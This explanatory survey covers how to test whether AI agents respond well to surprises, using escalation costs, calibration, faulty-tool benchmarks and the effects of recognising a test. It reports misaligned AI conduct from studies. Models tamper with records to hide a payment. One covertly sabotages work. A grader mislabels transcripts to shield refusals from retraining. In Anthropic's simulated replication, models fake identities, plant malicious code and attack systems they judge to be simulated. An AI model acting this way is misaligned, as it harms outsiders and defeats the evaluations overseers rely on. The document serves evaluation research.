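In the simulated shops, the two-minute-old order has four possible explanations: a developer placed it as a test, the server's clock is wrong, the copy is live and the shop's settings show this, or the copy is live and only the developer knows. In this example, the four cases are equally common. The agent earns 1 point for the right outcome, loses 1 for deleting a live copy, and gets nothing for leaving an unused copy in place. It also loses 0.1 for running a set of checks and 0.4 for asking a question. Running the checks explains the order in the first three cases and turns up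 nothing in the last.

| Response | Test order | Wrong clock | Live, settings reveal it | Live, only the developer knows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always delete | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always leave the copy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always ask | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Check, and ask if the order is still unexplained | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Investigating scores better than any fixed response here, but that depends on the mix of cases and the penalties. If 97% of the copies were unused, always deleting would average 0.94 and checking only about 0.89, so the agent would learn to delete without checking. A developer could prevent this with a realistic penalty for destroying a live database. Making live copies more common than they really are would also work, but the agent might then learn that half of all strange orders mean disaster and raise too many alarms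 in real work. The training set should therefore vary how common each cause is and give the agent clues about this, such as a log of past clock faults. It should also include many tasks in which nothing surprising happens.

None of these studies trained an agent on such a set. Damani and colleagues came close by removing different amounts of evidence from similar questions, so that no fixed level of confidence would score well. Their model became well calibrated on those questions, but it couldn't run checks. Anthropic's training included ordinary tasks and impossible versions of them, which should teach an agent to tell when to persist and when to stop. But on the impossible versions, it rewarded the agent only for accepting failure, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent can learn to investigate a surprise before choosing how to respond.

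## Testing whether an agent's responses are well calibrated

An agent can state well-calibrated probabilities and still respond badly. For example, it might correctly estimate a 5% chance that a database is live, then delete it without checking. Its responses are well calibrated if it takes more care when it is more likely to be wrong and when a mistake would do more harm. At the same 5%, the agent should be willing to delete the database if a working backup exists, but not if the deletion would be permanent.

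DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured beliefs and responses separately. Before any fine-tuning, they told eight models how accurate each prediction was likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, which would make sense if a mistake were about twice as bad as an escalation, and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick, which would make sense if it were about 12 times as bad. The prompts didn't specify how bad either outcome was, so neither model was wrong, but a company that deployed either one untested would get a threshold that nobody had chosen.

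The models' estimates of their own accuracy didn't predict these thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated its accuracy, yet it was among the quickest to escalate. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but they were up to 38 percentage points too low on loan applications and up to 27 too high on toxic comments.

An agent still needs good probabilities to respond well. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes an agent that keeps estimating its chance of success as it works, and hands the task to a stronger model when that has a higher expected benefit than continuing. In simulations, the method failed when the estimates were badly calibrated.

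### The same surprise with different causes

A test, like a training set, should vary the cause of the same surprise so that an agent can't score well by always responding the same way. Matched episodes about the shop would all begin with the same instruction and the same two-minute-old order, and would differ only in the results of later checks.

| True cause | What a good check finds | Right outcome |
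|---|---|---|
| Chance | A developer's account placed a single dummy order | Delete the copy |
| Fault | The server's clock is wrong, and the order is two years old | Delete the copy and report the clock |
| Change | The shop switched to the copy this morning | Keep the copy and tell the developer |
| Wrong model | A branch has used the copy for months | Keep the copy and question the rest of the instructions |
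| Planted | An outsider wrote the row, and no payment matches it | Pause the deletion and report the intrusion |
| No surprise | The newest order is two years old | Delete the copy |

The last row needs many episodes, as in training. Testers should also run each version with and without a backup, so that the right action sometimes differs even when the evidence is the same. They should keep everything else the same, including the wording of the messages, or the agent may recognize the harmless versions from incidental differences in phrasing.

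*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a testing tool that changes one tool response and keeps the rest the same, so testers can attribute any change in the agent's behaviour to that response.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports the closest published experiment to this design. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading. In each run, either the tools worked normally or one fault occurred. A tool might time out, disappear, reject a parameter as though someone had renamed it, or return a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. All of these are faults, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can tell a fault from a real change.

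Kraishan also found that testers must repeat the fault-free runs. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. After a timeout, 60% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, which is within the normal variation between runs but would look like a serious loss if compared with perfect agreement. Only the missing tool clearly reduced agreement, to 40%.

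### Scoring each step separately

A single success score can't show where an agent went wrong. The agent may have missed the surprise, chosen a useless check, drawn the wrong conclusion from a good one, or known the answer and acted badly anyway.

To measure how well an agent notices problems, testers have to know how often it reports problems when there are none. In Kraishan's experiment, agents treated a result as a problem in 91% of cases when the tool returned an error message and 59% when it returned a wrong value. But they also did so in 27% of cases when nothing was wrong, so wrong values raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. An AI judge classified the cases from what the agent wrote next, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as missing it.

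The agent's choice of check is easier to score. Testers know what result each check would give under each possible cause, so they can calculate how much information the chosen check could have provided. Rereading the same order, for example, would score zero because it could provide no new information.

To test whether an agent's beliefs are well calibrated, testers can ask it for a probability and apply a proper scoring rule. The question might make the agent more careful, so testers should ask it in a copy of the run and let the original continue undisturbed. Anthropic questioned its models in this way after the 2026 incidents and found that a general question about the situation often got a different answer from a pointed one about the internet, so testers need to use the same wording throughout.

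An ordinary program can score most actions by checking whether the copy still exists and who received a message. Testers should also score what the agent tells its user. In Kraishan's experiment, wrong values had little measurable effect on the system's final state, but an agent that read a wrong number could still repeat it in its report.

Separate scores showed a difference that a success rate would have hidden. Kraishan compared three models trained for extended reasoning with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10 points more often, and they recovered about equally often. The reasoning models tested were all fairly old or small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so newer ones may not share the weakness in noticing problems.

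Where testers do need an AI grader, they should hide the agent's reasoning from it, because a persuasive excuse can sway the grade. A grader may also favour one result because of its consequences. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When the prompt said that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly labelled 86% of them compliant. When the prompt attached that consequence to the "compliant" label instead, the model wrongly labelled 17% compliant. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the 86% error rate to 7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 76% of cases. Testers should therefore not tell graders how their verdicts will be used.

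### Adding up the costs

Suppose a test has 200 episodes, and the agent should escalate in 20 of them. Each miss adds 100 penalty points and each needless escalation adds 5. An agent that always escalates gets 180 × 5 = 900 points, and one that never escalates gets 20 × 100 = 2,000. A selective agent that catches 16 of the 20 and raises 18 needless alarms gets 4 × 100 + 18 × 5 = 490.

| Agent | Right decisions | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
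|---|---|---|---|
| Always escalates | 10% | 900 | 900 |
| Never escalates | 90% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Selective | 89% | 490 | 4,090 |

The agent that never escalates would rank first if agents were scored by their number of right decisions, although its mistakes cost about four times as much as the selective agent's. If a miss costs 1,000, always escalating is best by a wide margin. The selective agent has the lowest cost of the three only when a miss costs between about 5.60 and 202.50.

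This comparison treats each agent's behaviour as fixed. A well-calibrated agent would escalate more readily if it knew that a miss cost 1,000, so testers should tell it the costs, vary them, and see whether its behaviour changes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran a simple version of this test. GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice 65% of the time by default, 76% when the prompt said that a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, and 87% when it also did more reasoning.

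The result also depends on how common real problems are. The selective agent catches 80% of the episodes that matter and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. If only one episode in 1,000 mattered, as might be true in ordinary work, this agent's total penalty over 1,000 episodes would be about 520, while that of an agent that never escalated would be 100. Tests contain far more surprises than real work, so testers should report the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately so that users can calculate the penalty for their own setting.

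Twenty important episodes are also too few for a precise estimate. An agent that catches 16 of them could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.

### Benchmarks for asking and escalating

HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues, is the most developed test of whether agents ask for help when they need it. Its 300 programming and database tasks contain 1,131 gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description.

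The benchmark scores an agent's questions on recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about) and precision (the share of its questions that address a gap). Its combined score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. On database tasks in spring 2026, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 23% and a precision of 54%, so it asked too little. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 59% and a precision of 36%, so it found more of the gaps, but a larger share of its questions didn't address one. Ask-F1 doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is. In the 200-episode example, the selective agent would score 59% and the agent that always escalates would score 18%, even when the penalty for a miss is 1,000 and always escalating is the better policy.

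In the spring, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. Newer models do much better on the leaderboard Trinh and colleagues had published by early December 2026. Its scores appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77% |
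| GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% |

The best models now do about as well when they have to ask for information as the spring models did when they were given all of it. Some of the gain may come from changes to the test, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 24% in the original paper. But the gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 on the same leaderboard is large. These scores don't show whether the newer models also ask fewer needless questions, since an agent can ask several and still solve the task. The benchmark also lacks tasks that require no questions.

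A test can also count only one kind of failure. In the scenario about Marcus, the founder closing his startup, Lynch and colleagues counted how often models tampered with the company's records to hide his payment. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. An agent that kept the records intact but sent confidential warnings to investors would still get a perfect score. The researchers describe such cases separately, but a test of calibrated responses has to count both kinds.

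### Benchmarks with faulty tools

Other benchmarks test what agents do when a tool fails. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built 400 tasks and compared normal runs with runs that had one of four kinds of fault. Each fault either produced an error message or returned a wrong result in the normal format, such as a negative number of items in stock, and either went away after one call or lasted for the rest of the run. Agents could succeed by retrying, by switching to another tool or, if no other tool could do the job, by ending the task properly.

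The researchers ran each model with a standard prompt and again with one that warned it about failures. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Model | No fault | Average over the four faults | Average with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 26% | 46% |

Wrong results in the normal format lowered success the most. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 6% of these tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7% to 9%. The warning raised these figures to 25–28% for Claude and 34–43% for Gemini, and it hardly affected their success when the tools worked. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) similarly found, across 15,456 test cases, that agents that did well with working tools often did badly with faulty ones, especially when the fault was in what a tool returned.

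Kraishan also prompted two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after each tool call whether the result was what they expected. This made no clear difference to how often they noticed problems. The models and measures differed from those of Zhu and colleagues, but the type of prompt may also matter. A warning about failures gives the agent evidence that faults are more likely, whereas an instruction to check only directs it to pay attention. Testers should therefore also report results without a warning, because nobody warns an agent at work that a tool is about to fail.

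### A simple test for bias

Testers can find out whether an agent misread evidence through ignorance or bias by comparing its interpretation during a run with that of a fresh copy. Anthropic made this comparison in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) to obtain the figures of 79% and 1% for Claude Mythos 5.

A fairer version would also show the copy the original instructions and ask the agent and the copy the same question. Even then, a difference between their answers could be harmless, because the agent may have learned something relevant earlier in the run.

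Testers could strengthen the comparison by giving two agents the same evidence but opposite tasks. One agent's task would be to delete the shop's copy if nobody uses it, and the other's would be to repair the copy if the shop depends on it. If each agent tends to reach the conclusion that lets it finish its task, the evidence can't explain the difference. None of these studies included this test.

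Testers can also show the same transcript to different models. Anthropic replayed key moments from its incidents with nine models and recorded how often each one held back from the next harmful step. When the replay began after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and Claude Opus 5 held back every time. But when it began after the internal research model had started on its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. Opus 5 would have looked either excellent or terrible if Anthropic had used only one of these two transcripts. Claude Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75% to 85% of replays in each of the three incidents tested. Like Anthropic's other replays, these don't show what Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 would have done from the start.

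### Anthropic's simulated replication

To see how models behave from the start, Anthropic built a simulation of the incidents. Each model had to complete a security exercise on a realistic simulated internet, where the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Another AI model ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic counted an action as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system.

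Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The newest models did much better than Mythos 5, but the older Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower rate than either, at 21%. Anthropic advises against reading much into the exact ranking, because it depends on how the model running the simulation behaves.

The central problem is that the models acted harmfully only after correctly calling something in the environment fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it called the computer systems real but the people bots or actors.

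This could mean the models would leave real people alone. But in the real incidents, Mythos 5 also called its environment simulated, and it was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it correctly described as real, so a model can attack without calling its target simulated.

The simulation can't measure how often an agent mistakes a real system for a fake one. Suppose two agents each recognize a simulation in 80% of runs and act harmfully in half of those, so both score 40%. Suppose also that the first mistakes real systems for fake ones 1% of the time and the second does so 50% of the time. If each acts harmfully in half of those cases too, the first would do harm in 0.5% of similar real cases and the second in 25%.

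Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5 did, and they were less likely to do serious harm when they reached that conclusion. The second difference is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on how convincing the simulation was. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognized that they were being tested.

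Recognizing a test can distort the result, because an agent may behave worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or better if it thinks somebody is watching. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment on covert sabotage, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced a suspicion in 12 of 20 runs that it was being tested. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these are too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

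### Reducing the effect of recognizing a test

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. In its replication, Anthropic used a language model to write the messages from simulated people, and it says the style of those messages may have revealed the simulation. Better messages would help, but more capable models will probably also get better at spotting clues. Greater realism also makes it more understandable for an agent to mistake a fake environment for a real one, so testers have to decide beforehand which clues a careful agent should notice.

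Testers can also exclude runs in which the agent says it suspects a test. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples this way. But an agent may have suspicions it doesn't write down, and excluding runs could make the remaining sample unrepresentative.

Transcripts of real incidents avoid the problem of fake evidence, at least up to the point where the replay begins. But there are few of them, and they mostly record situations where a model has already failed. Developers could add ordinary cases in which an agent handled a real surprise well.

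Another approach is to make the agent's behavior depend less on whether it thinks the environment is real. Testers could state which systems the agent may touch and count any harmful action elsewhere as a failure, whatever the agent believed. An agent that follows such limits would be safer when it mistakes a real system for a fake one. The rule would make some agents needlessly cautious in simulations, but that usually does little harm. This is the most promising of these remedies, though it can't rule out that an agent respects the limits only when it suspects a test.

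Testers therefore also need evidence from outside tests. After the incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and testing, for signs of internet access. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic had Claude review. The search found the four known incidents but no others as severe. Such a search works best for dramatic failures. If an agent quietly dismisses a warning and deletes something that nobody misses for months, the transcript may look like ordinary work.

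A company could measure these less visible mistakes in its own agents' work. The people who receive escalations could mark which ones were needless, and reviewers could examine a random sample of the runs in which the agent didn't escalate. The sample would have to be large. If one such run in 1,000 contains a serious miss, a sample of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of including none.
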